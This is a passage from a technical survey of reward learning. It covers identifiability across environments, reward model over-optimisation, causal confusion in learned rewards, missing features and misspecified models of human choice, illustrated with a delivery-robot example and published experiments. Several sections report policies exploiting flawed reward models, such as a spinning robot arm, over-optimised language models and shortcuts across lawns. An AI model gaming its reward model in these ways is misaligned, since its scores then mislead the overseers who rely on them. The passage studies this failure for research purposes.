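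Larian and colleagues prove the general result. Take the differences in feature totals between all pairs of trajectories in one environment, along with every vector that you can make by scaling and adding them. This set is the span of the differences. If a second environment contains a difference outside the span, then some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment and contradict some feedback from the second. The proof constructs such weights by adding to the true ones a vector at right angles to the whole span, which no feedback from the first environment can detect. (These are also the directions in which the confidence ellipsoid stays wide.)

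In 200 small grid layouts drawn at random, the weights that fit every optimal demonstration formed only a thin wedge in some layouts and a large region in others. The feedback was complete every time, so the differences came from the layouts.

### Demonstrations for a small budget, comparisons for a large one

The kind of feedback also affects how much ambiguity remains. Demonstrations narrowed the weights most at every amount of feedback Larian and colleagues tried, from 1 to 20 pieces. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge of possible weights. Comparisons narrowed the weights far less at first, but almost as much by 15 to 20 pieces. With corrections and emergency stops, the range of possible weights stopped shrinking while it was still much wider.

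The order is different with unlimited feedback. Comparisons then leave the least ambiguity, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons can rank any two trajectories, whereas demonstrations don't rank two bad ones against each other. An emergency stop only compares ways of continuing a single trajectory, so it gives no information about features that trajectory never touches. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller region than each of the other three kinds of feedback, unless that kind already implies every comparison. The proofs assume a person who never errs, and in the experiment this order didn't appear within 20 pieces of feedback.

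Knowing which of two bad trajectories is better helps a robot little if it will stay in one environment, because complete demonstrations already show it the best action in every state. The ranking becomes useful when the robot moves to an environment where those two trajectories are the only ones available.

### Choosing where to ask

If one environment leaves ambiguity, the remedy is feedback from another. Larian and colleagues give a method by which a teacher who knows the true reward can choose environments:

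1. For each available environment, list every inequality on the weights that some piece of feedback there could supply, and remove duplicates.
2. Choose the environment that supplies the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
3. Within those environments, choose pieces of feedback in the same way until they cover the whole list too.

The resulting feedback covered the full list in both test worlds, whereas the same amount of random feedback covered only a small part of it. This explains the zero regret on held-out grid layouts. The number of environments needed depended on the kind of feedback. Demonstrations in the gridworld needed 4.3 environments on average, and emergency stops in the lava world needed 12. Stops were also the weakest kind of feedback when the lava world results were broken down by layout, leaving an average regret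 of 0.188 while the other three kinds left none.

The held-out layouts came from the same random generator as the training layouts, so a few well-chosen training layouts would probably test most of what the held-out ones required. But if a robot were trained only on streets without lawns, it would learn nothing about lawns, even from a hundred streets.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate exactly how much a single environment hides when the learner has no feature map. Suppose there are 100 states with 4 actions each. The reward function then consists of 400 numbers. A person's policy gives 4 probabilities in each state, but they must add up to 1, so it reveals only 300 independent numbers and leaves 100 open. Cao and colleagues show that these correspond to the values of the 100 states, meaning how much the person expects to gain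 from each state onwards. For any list of values v, the reward

f(s, a) = λ·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′ | s, a)·v(s′)

explains the observed policy π perfectly. Here T gives the probabilities of the next states, and λ measures how random the person's choices are, much like 1/β. If someone always steers the robot through the park, they might like the park or they might like where it leads, and their policy alone can't show which.

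A second environment can settle this, for example one in which the park leads somewhere else. Cao and colleagues prove that if actions lead to sufficiently different results in the two environments, a learner can recover the reward up to an added constant, which does not affect behaviour. Two people with the same reward function but different discount factors can also settle it. In the example, the two policies together give 400 equations for 200 unknown values. When the environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, so small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the recovered reward.

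This is more optimistic than the theorem about new environments because Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that letting the reward depend on the next state as well exposes ambiguity that the simpler form hides. Each environment then reveals only an average over next states, and two averages won't generally be enough to recover all the separate rewards.

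A learner doesn't know the true reward, so it can't use Larian and colleagues' method, but it may have another way to choose its environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates ambiguity in how the reward is written down from ambiguity that comes from watching a person in too few environments. If a learner could watch the person in any environment it chose, it would need a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error. For learners with fewer options, the paper gives a greedy method that picks the environments that most reduce the volume of possible rewards. For the delivery robot, two answers on a street with a lawn are more informative than the thousand on the street without one.

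### A reward model can be accurate and still mislead

Even when feedback could in principle identify the reward, a finite sample may contain little information about the situations that matter. Developers can easily overlook this coverage problem when they train a single reward model and test it on held-out comparisons instead of computing a posterior.

Suppose developers record 1,000 comparisons of routes by someone who never errs, and lawns make a difference in only one of them. A reward model that ignores lawns will agree with the person 99.9% of the time. If the developers test it on 500 new comparisons of the same sort, they have a 61% chance of finding no mistakes. But a robot that optimises its routes for this reward model will take every shortcut across a lawn that it can find, so lawns will be common in its routes even though they were rare in the data.

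A Bayesian learner with the same data would be better able to detect this problem, because it keeps track of alternative reward functions and a single reward model does not. If hardly any of the feedback involved lawns, its posterior would still include reward functions with heavy lawn penalties (unless the prior excluded them), and the value-at-risk of its regret would be high.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies when a low error in the reward model guarantees low regret. The error is the average difference between the learned reward and the true one over the situations and actions in the data, divided by the range of the true reward.

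If every combination of state and action has some chance of appearing in the data, then a small enough error does guarantee low regret. To see why, let p be the probability of the rarest combination and ε the average error. The error at any one combination can't be more than ε/p, or it would push the average above ε. Adding up the errors along a trajectory and allowing for mistakes about both the learned policy and the best one gives

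regret ≤ 2ε / (p(1 − γ))

with rewards between 0 and 1. This is reassuring only in small problems. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and data spread perfectly evenly, p is 1 in 10,000. To keep regret below 1, when the largest possible return is 10, the average error has to be below 0.000005.

The other result is negative. If a policy has high regret, and the states and actions it goes through make up less than a fraction ε of the data, then some reward model with an average error below ε makes that policy optimal. Such a model is easy to construct by giving the highest possible reward to everything the policy does and copying the true reward everywhere else. Better data collection cannot always prevent this. If there are more than 1/ε bad policies with no states and actions in common, at least one of them must account for less than ε of the data, however the developers distribute it.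 With an error of 1%, 101 such policies are enough, and a large environment has far more ways than that to do badly.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, as it usually does for language models. Their theorem proves that a misleading reward model exists, but whether training will produce one has to be tested by experiment.

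### How optimisation wears out a reward model

The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring what people really want at every stage of training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a person. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked its gold score.

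They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest, while reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. The curves fit simple formulas:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

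Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the policy. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and by d = a/b the gain has fallen back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it held up to 60,000.

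If the reward model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, this fall would not occur. If the true reward and the noise had equal variances, for example, the true reward would keep rising, half as fast as the score. The fall means that the errors are worse than such noise, and that searching for high scores leads to them.

More data raised the gold scores and reduced the damage from over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A penalty on the KL divergence worked like stopping early and didn't improve the best gold score available at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and amount of data. They found only weak evidence for this, and held-out loss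 is an average over a fixed data set, so it doesn't measure how well a reward model scores the answers that optimisation will produce.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

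### How much optimisation the data can support

A developer who can't see the gold score doesn't know where the peak is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, try to work it out from the amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that has learned from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K can then improve on the starting policy by at most

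σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K applies because a policy close to the original can't be very selective. The limit from M applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Any other answer is an average one as far as the policy can tell, so it can do no better than pick the best of the relevant answers it has data on.

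The largest of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by M by only 37%. The formula also suggests that there is little to gain from optimising once K exceeds roughly log(pM), and doubling the data raises that threshold by just 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score followed the square root of log M closely, with R² values between 0.95 and 0.99. M and √M fitted far less well, but for the smallest reward models, log M fitted about as well as its square root. The gold model stood in for people throughout, and the researchers needed it to locate each peak.

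The theory explains why the gains level off, but not why they reverse. Its reward model scores each answer by its average true reward under a correct posterior. The true reward of an answer picked for its high score therefore equals that score on average, and more optimisation can't lower the average true reward. The falling curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments therefore show that trained reward models don't behave like averages over a correct posterior.

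### Does held-out accuracy predict the trained policy?

Developers commonly compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. The best model in the published ranking scored 84%, and leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the earlier RewardBench.

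Accuracy on this benchmark correlated strongly with results from best-of-n sampling but predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less reliably. In reinforcement learning, a high-scoring reward model could produce a poor policy, especially if it was built from a different family of language models than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply choosing the top-ranked model. The difference between the two methods makes sense in terms of coverage, because best-of-n selects from answers the original language model already gives, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the model and therefore the answers the reward model has to judge.

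Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify a separate reason why accuracy can mislead. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also needs noticeable differences between their scores. If a model gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to produce, training has almost nothing to work with. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

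(variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

If the variance of a reward model's scores is a million times smaller, the minimum time needed to raise the true reward is 100 times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than one that gets nearly every ranking wrong. Since the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to give, the same reward model can work well for training one language model and badly for another. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory, and in some of them training on a learned reward model gave better results than training on the true reward. A developer would at least notice the slow progress, because the reward model's own score also rises slowly. Over-optimisation is harder to spot because that score looks excellent.

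A small set of feedback may not even be enough to identify bad reward functions. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for a racing game and wanted to discard the bad ones before spending days on training. They scored each reward function by how often it agreed with stored preferences between pairs of driving recordings, and checked whether the scores predicted which trained agent would be preferred. The scores did comfortably better than chance only after about 100 preferences. The main experiments collected 10 per round for at most four rounds, so the researchers concluded that the filter had probably not helped much. The check may even have overstated how well small sets predict, because the researchers drew those sets from the same 400 preferences they were trying to predict. Those preferences came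 from a vision-language model, which agreed with human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time.

Razin and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the training prompts and to the policy's current answers, so its accuracy on other answers may not matter. This suggests that a better test would collect new comparisons on what the trained policy does. People could compare its answers with those of the original model, which would expose the kind of decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Such a test can certify an improvement over a baseline, but it can't certify low regret. People inspecting the delivery robot's new routes would soon notice it crossing lawns, but they wouldn't discover a better route that neither the old policy nor the new one ever takes.

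## The assumption of a known feature map

The delivery robot can be unsure how much a person minds crossing a lawn because its designers made lawns one of its features. It can't be unsure about anything they left out. The certificate that Trinh and colleagues compute assumes that some list of weights w* satisfies

R*(s) = w*·φ(s)

in every state s that the learner will face, including states that never came up in the feedback. For this to be true, the feature map φ must include everything the person cares about, the learner must measure each feature correctly, and the person's reward R* must be a weighted sum of the features.

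A feature map can be wrong in four ways:

| Failure | Example on the delivery job |
|---|---|
| Missing feature | The person dislikes noise, which the robot doesn't record |
| Superfluous feature | The robot records the colour of the paving, which the person ignores |
| Mismeasured feature | An old map shows a lawn at half its real size |
| Wrong form of combination | The person minds the robot crossing a lawn only when the lawn is wet |

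A superfluous feature is the least serious failure, because the equation still holds when that feature's weight is zero. A Bayesian learner may need extra feedback to discover that the weight is zero, but its hypotheses include the true one. With the other failures, there may be no correct weights to find.

Measurement errors do no harm if they are consistent. A robot that always records half the real lawn can learn double the penalty per unit and still choose the right routes. Errors can lead to wrong choices when they differ between the feedback and the job. Suppose the robot has correctly learned that a unit of lawn is as bad as 3 minutes, and moves to a street where its map shows 1 unit of lawn on the short route instead of 2. The short route takes 2 minutes and the lawn-free one takes 6. The robot scores them −5 and −6 and crosses the lawn, but the true scores are −8 and −6.

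Adding wetness to the list wouldn't help with the person who minds only wet lawns. Wetness is the same on both routes, so a separate term for it changes both scores equally. The robot needs a feature for the amount of wet lawn it crosses. Designers can always repair a wrong combination by adding a suitable feature, but they have to think of it.

### A nursery beside the lawn

Suppose the person does not care about lawns but dislikes noise by a nursery, and considers a unit of noise as bad as 3 minutes of travel. On the original street the nursery is beside the lawn, so the short route crosses 2 units of lawn and makes 2 units of noise. For this person the short route scores −2 − 6 = −8 and the long route scores −5, the same as under R2. With β = 0.5, two choices of the long route again raise the probability of R2 above 95%.

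The robot then moves to a street with a new paved route past a nursery.

| Route | Minutes | Lawn | Noise | Score under R1 | Score under R2 | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paved | 3 | 0 | 2 | −3 | −3 | −9 |
| Quiet | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The paved route scores higher under both R1 and R2, so the robot certifies zero regret with 100% confidence, whatever its prior. Its true regret is 4. Considering other lawn penalties wouldn't help, because neither route crosses a lawn.

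More answers from the original street only make the robot surer of R2, which predicts them perfectly. Even answers from the new street leave the certificate unchanged. The person picks the quiet route 88% of the time, while R1 and R2 both predict 27%. Since the two predictions are equally bad, Bayes' rule doesn't change the odds between them. (A robot that compared its predictions with the answers would have a clue that something was wrong, but the certificate doesn't require that comparison.)

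### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced failures like this one in simulated robots. They trained neural reward models on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward, and gave the models all the information needed to compute that reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

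| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies above the good ones, so the fault was in the rewards, not the policy training. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the reward model relies on something that is only correlated with what the person wants.

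In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin. Its joint speeds had no effect on the true reward, but high speeds were slightly more common in high-reward states in the training data. Removing superfluous features like these improved the policy greatly, and performance fell almost linearly with the number of them left in.

Removing irrelevant features didn't help in the feeding task, because the problem was with distance, which is relevant. Most training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The model learned to reduce the signed distance, which becomes negative behind the head, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the head. A network can easily compute the absolute distance, but this one had little training data from behind the head, where the signed and absolute distances differ.

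The researchers also hid a feature. Feeding succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's input included the food on the spoon, but only 4% of the time when it didn't, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the robot needed that feature only to learn what the task was. Without it, the reward model put extra weight on the spoon's distance and on movements unrelated to the true reward, much as the delivery robot wrongly treated the lawn as the cause.

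Scratching shows how hard it can be to learn the right combination. A scratch requires contact far enough from the previous contact point, without too much force. The model had all these measurements, but adding data, enlarging the network and removing superfluous features did not produce a policy that could scratch. Adding one feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred drastically improved performance.

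A Bayesian learner could have remained unsure whether joint speed or distance to the target mattered, and kept asking for feedback, but it would not have been unsure whether food mattered, because it couldn't see the food.

### When the teacher sees more than the learner

How much regret can a missing feature cause? Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, answer this for a learner that imitates a teacher's feature totals. A matrix A converts the teacher's features into the ones the learner sees, in the simplest case by deleting some. They define the teaching risk as

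ρ = max w*·v, over all v of length at most 1 with Av = 0

Each v is a change in the true features that the learner can't see, and ρ is the most that such a change can matter to the teacher. With w* scaled to length 1, ρ lies between 0 and 1. In the nursery example, w* is proportional to (−1, 0, −3) and the robot can't see noise, so ρ = 3/√10, or about 0.95. If lawn were the only feature it couldn't see, ρ would be 0, because this person doesn't care about lawns.

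Suppose the learner imitates the teacher so well that the feature totals it can see differ by less than ε. Haug and colleagues prove that the true gap in performance is then less than

ε/σ + ρ·D

Here D is the largest distance between the true feature totals of two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a change the learner can see. More demonstrations reduce ε but do not change ρ·D. A teacher who knows w* can easily compute ρ, but the learner can't, because it knows neither w* nor the features it is missing.

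Perfect demonstrations can even be a poor choice. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards rising from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and a learner that can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes right and alternates between the last two cells. To this learner, going left and alternating between the two worst cells looks the same. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the cell to its right, the demonstration is worse, but the worst policy the learner could mistake for it is much better than alternating between the two worst cells.

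They also prove that if ρ is above 0 and a smoothness condition holds, the teacher's best policy looks suboptimal under every reward function the learner can express. The learner might then conclude that the teacher makes mistakes. The smoothness condition doesn't hold for a choice between two routes, which is how R2 could explain the person's choices perfectly.

In random gridworlds with 100 true features, learners with a lower teaching risk performed more consistently. Many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, so the bound is pessimistic. Haug and colleagues propose that the teacher add features, each time picking the one that most reduces the risk. This consistently beat adding features at random, but it again requires a teacher who knows which features the learner lacks.

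### Asking people for their reasons

A person could tell the robot about the nursery in one sentence. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested how much such stated reasons help, using a robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. They trained on two tasks together, picking up and placing. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and they swapped the colours for the test. The table shows how often the reward model favoured the right trajectory in the picking task after the swap.

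| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 57% | 63% | 60% | 69% |
| Choices with reasons | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |

The reason given for a choice was always that the cube was larger. ReCouPLe splits its numerical representation of a trajectory into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, then trains the first part to explain the choice. It still scored 78% when only a quarter of 1,000 comparisons came with reasons. With camera images as input, the model that learned from choices alone was right only 17% of the time, so its predictions depended mostly on colour.

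The comparisons and reasons were simulated, and the reasons were always true. The robot's input also included the size of each cube. A reason can help a learner choose among things it already senses, but the delivery robot would still need a way to detect noise or find nurseries on a map.

Language models can also propose which measurements matter. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks the relevant ones among 19 numbers that describe the scene. Training then penalizes the reward model if its score changes when the other numbers do. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that only fed the instruction to the reward model. The marks themselves contained both superfluous and missing entries:

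| Instruction | Relevant numbers that GPT-4o marked | Marked numbers that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 79% |
| Ambiguous | 91% | 53% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 88% | 71% |

Clarification removed many superfluous entries but did not fix the missing ones, which are more dangerous for a certificate. Deleting all unmarked numbers worked poorly when GPT-4o supplied the marks, but the penalty worked despite GPT-4o's errors.

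*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) sorts features into those that earlier demonstrations taught well, those they neglected and those that are irrelevant. The learner keeps what it inferred about the well-taught features, starts over on the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. In simulation, this beat a standard method for choosing questions by up to 30.8% when few questions were asked. The robot also tells people which neglected features to focus on, which improved learning in a user study. But the method needs a list of candidate features in advance, and a person who follows the robot's advice to think only about lawns will no longer avoid the nursery.

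### Designing the list

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method that starts without a list of features. Designers write down the objectives of a task and ask why each one matters, until they reach objectives that matter for their own sake. For example, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". Asking why the robot should take the long route might lead a designer to mention the nursery.

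The designers then find something measurable for each objective. In Shi and Knox's driving example, peak acceleration stands in for collisions. This could cause measurement error because hard braking that prevents a collision also produces a high value. Shi and Knox warn that an objective may have no measurable substitute, or only one that a policy can exploit. They suggest using several substitutes, so that a policy could exploit them all at once only by behaving roughly as intended.

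Next, an algorithm uses a diagram of what causes what to select the cheapest set of measurements that covers all the others. A measurement is covered if the set includes it or covers all of its direct causes. If the diagram omits a cause, the set can look complete when it isn't. Finally, the person answers comparison questions to narrow down the weights. If the answers contain no errors, the number of questions needed is proportional to n·log κ, where n is the number of features and κ grows as the required precision increases.

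Shi and Knox defend linear rewards because they are easy to compute with and interpret, and because a feature can itself be a nonlinear function. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, show how a learner might acquire such a function. For example, distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot but not when it is cold. Their robot shows a person two situations and asks which one better respects a given feature, such as distance from the stove. From the answers, it learns to adjust the feature so that all distances from a cold stove count as equal. With these adjusted features, it needed a tenth as many preference questions as methods that learned the effect of context indirectly. Twelve people who tried the method could teach their own preferences. The designers still had to supply the original features, and the robot had to have a way to sense the stove's heat.

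Researchers make the same linear assumption about moral values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn how to score each value on a named list, then represent a person's value system as a weighted sum of the scores. In their simulation of route choices in Shanghai, correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn, as the lawn and the nursery did. A weighted sum also implies that enough of one value can make up for any loss of another. Someone who would never accept a risk to a child for a faster delivery doesn't fit this model, though a very large weight may produce the same decisions.

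### Can neural networks learn the features themselves?

One could object that modern systems don't need a list of features, because a large network learns its own from text or images. Learning features removes one source of error, since a pretrained language model can represent far more than two or three. The reward networks in Tien and colleagues' experiments were small (two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units) and had no pretraining, so the results may overstate the problem for larger models.

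A network can't learn a feature if its input lacks the necessary information, and it may learn the wrong feature even when the information is there. Agents in the video game CoinRun see the whole screen, but if the coin is always on the right during training, they can learn to run right instead of getting the coin, as *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes. When two features always occur together in the data, the training procedure determines which one the network uses, and the designers may not know which. One partial remedy is to search inside the network for features that people can interpret. For choices in moral dilemmas, *From Weights to Words* (2026) names dimensions that people may care about and then locates each in a language model's internal representation.

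In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) model reward as linear in learned features. They train a network to learn the features from many raters' comparisons, then freeze them. A few comparisons from a new person are then enough to fit that person's weights. A linear certificate could use the frozen features as φ, but it would still assume that the new person's reward is a weighted sum of them.

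That depends on who the raters were. If 1% of people care about nurseries, a random group of 100 raters has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a group of 300 has a 5% chance. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's average error on the training data can be from its error across the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero however many comparisons each rater makes. For a given number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater.

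### What remains of the regret bound

A bound derived for a fixed, correct φ can survive a small error in φ. Suppose some weights in the learner's class predict the true reward to within η in every state, and the learner's policy has a regret of at most ε under those weights. Its true regret is then at most

ε + 2η/(1 − γ)

because the error can inflate the return of the learner's policy and reduce that of the best one, each by at most η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, an error of only 0.01 per state adds up to 0.4 to the regret. In the nursery example, there is no discounting and the error is 6 on the paved route and 0 on the quiet one, which turns an apparent advantage of 2 into a loss of 4.

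The learner can't estimate η from its feedback, because η also covers states where it has received none. The designers have to supply a limit on η from what they know about the person and the task. Learning from a slightly wrong φ is also not guaranteed to favour the weights that η refers to. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that an imperfect reward estimate can still give the right policy, and accounts for the size of the reward gaps between actions. Wide gaps help when the estimate at least ranks the actions correctly, but the delivery robot's estimate did not.

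Adding features makes η smaller but requires more feedback. Suppose the designers add noise to the robot's list, along with a reward function R3 that penalizes noise as this person does. If the robot starts with equal odds on all three reward functions and the person chooses the long route twice on the original street, R2 and R3 end up at 49% each, because they predict the same answers there. On the paved street, different routes are best under R2 and R3, so the robot fails the 95% test and asks for feedback there. If the person picks the quiet route three times in a row, the probability of R3 rises to 97% and the robot can certify the right route.

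Three more answers is a small price, and in theory the price rises slowly. In Barreto and colleagues' bound, the number of raters needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to

ln(2N/δ)

where N is the number of meaningfully different hypotheses and δ is the allowed chance of failure. If the learner distinguishes ten levels for each weight, going from 3 features to 30 multiplies N by 10²⁷ but the number of raters by only about 7, provided that the variation in the model's errors stays the same. However, the bound only limits how much worse the learned model predicts choices, on average, than the best one in its class. It doesn't limit regret on a new street.

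The robot also needed those three answers to come from a street where the lawn and the nursery were apart. Each extra feature may differ between the old streets and a new one, and the robot has to ask again whenever that difference might change the best route. If its designers listed everything that differs between streets, it might never stop asking. They let it stop by leaving out features like door numbers and paving colour, based on their own judgement that nobody cares about them.

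## The assumption of a correct human model

A delivery robot that has every relevant feature can still issue a false certificate if its model of how the person chooses is wrong. Its posterior depends on the Boltzmann model and on the β its designers chose. People can depart from this model randomly or systematically.

Suppose the designers set β to 1, but the person's true β is 0.5. One answer makes the robot 95.3% confident whichever route the person picks, so it always stops after a single question. But the person picks the route they prefer only 82% of the time, so 18% of these certificates are false, while the designers expected fewer than 5%. A robot that kept asking would settle on the right reward function even with the wrong β, because the person still picks the route they prefer more often than the other one.

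More answers don't fix a systematic error. Suppose the person's reward function is R2, but they choose routes in an app that shows only travel times and don't think about the lawn. They choose as someone with R1 would, picking the short route 82% of the time. If 16 of their first 20 answers favour the short route, the odds on R1 are about 65 million to one, and further answers raise them. Every delivery has a regret of 3, even though the robot has a feature for lawns and R2 is among its hypotheses.

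### Misjudging how reliable people are

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how a wrong β affects reward learning. A learner received five pieces of feedback about which colours of gridworld square a simulated person liked. It assumed a β of 1, used the true β, or fitted β beforehand to 20 pieces of feedback about reward functions it already knew. The fitted β worked about as well as the true one. Assuming a β of 1 gave much worse results when the simulated person was less reliable than that value implies, but did little harm when the person was more reliable.

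The asymmetry arises because a model with a high β treats mistakes as very unlikely. If someone with R2 picks the short route by accident, the model gives that answer a probability of 18% under R2 when β is 0.5, 5% when β is 1 and 0.25% when β is 2. One mistake can therefore almost rule out the truth. If the designers assume 0.5 and the true value is 1, the robot asks 2.2 questions on average instead of one, and only 0.25% of its certificates are false. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who are unsure of β to err on the low side.

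A wrong β can cause lasting errors, though, if the designers have also fixed the scale of the reward. Suppose the weight on minutes is fixed at −1, the robot considers every possible lawn penalty, and the person's true penalty is 3 minutes per unit. With a true β of 0.5, the person picks the long route on the original street 82% of the time. A robot that assumes a β of 1 explains this with an advantage of only 1.5 minutes, so it infers a penalty of 2.25. On the street where the long route takes 7 minutes, the person still prefers the long route by 1 minute, but the robot scores the short route 0.5 higher. If the weight on minutes were free and the questions covered several streets, the wrong β would halve every weight and the robot would still choose correctly.

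People may also be more reliable with some kinds of feedback than with others. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people teach reward functions through comparisons and through demonstrations, with controls that made the demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β separately for each kind improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Separate fitting helped most when the learner could choose which kind to request, because a learner that overestimates how reliable demonstrations are keeps asking for them. In simulation, comparisons gave more information than demonstrations when β was low, even if people were equally reliable at both, because an unreliable demonstrator has many uninformative actions to choose from and a comparison can leave those out.

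Fitting β can even reduce the harm from systematic errors. When simulated people were both short-sighted and too focused on extreme rewards, the learner's average regret was 0.37 with a β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of both biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between the last two figures may be noise. Fitting didn't help when simulated people overrated the chance of good outcomes, because the best β varied from one reward function to another.

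Calibration might not help with the person who overlooks lawns either. If the designers ask them to choose routes according to R2, the instructions mention lawns. The person then pays attention to lawns during calibration but not afterwards, so the fitted β looks fine.

### How far small errors spread

No human model will be exactly right, so designers need to know whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for a learner that picks the reward parameters θ that make the demonstrations most likely. They measured the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what people do and what the model predicts.

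The worst-case result applies when actions are continuous. For any set of demonstrations and any human model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the learner's squared error in θ is more than half the maximum that the parameter range allows. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, a very narrow spike in probability at one steering angle barely changes the divergence from the model but greatly changes how likely that demonstration is.

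Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and they prove a better result under an extra condition:

average of |θ̂ − θ*|² ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

Here θ̂ is the learner's estimate and θ* is the true value. The condition, called strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards in θ by at least c everywhere. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Since the bound is on the squared error, the divergence must fall by a factor of four to halve the bound on the error itself.

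The constant c can greatly affect the bound. In the delivery job with β = 0.5, if the lawn penalty is between 0 and 3 minutes, c is about 0.15 and the bound is 13 times the divergence. If the penalty can be as high as 10 minutes, c falls to 0.0002 and the bound is about 10,000 times the divergence. This is because someone with a 10-minute penalty almost never picks the short route, so their choices barely depend on the penalty's exact value.

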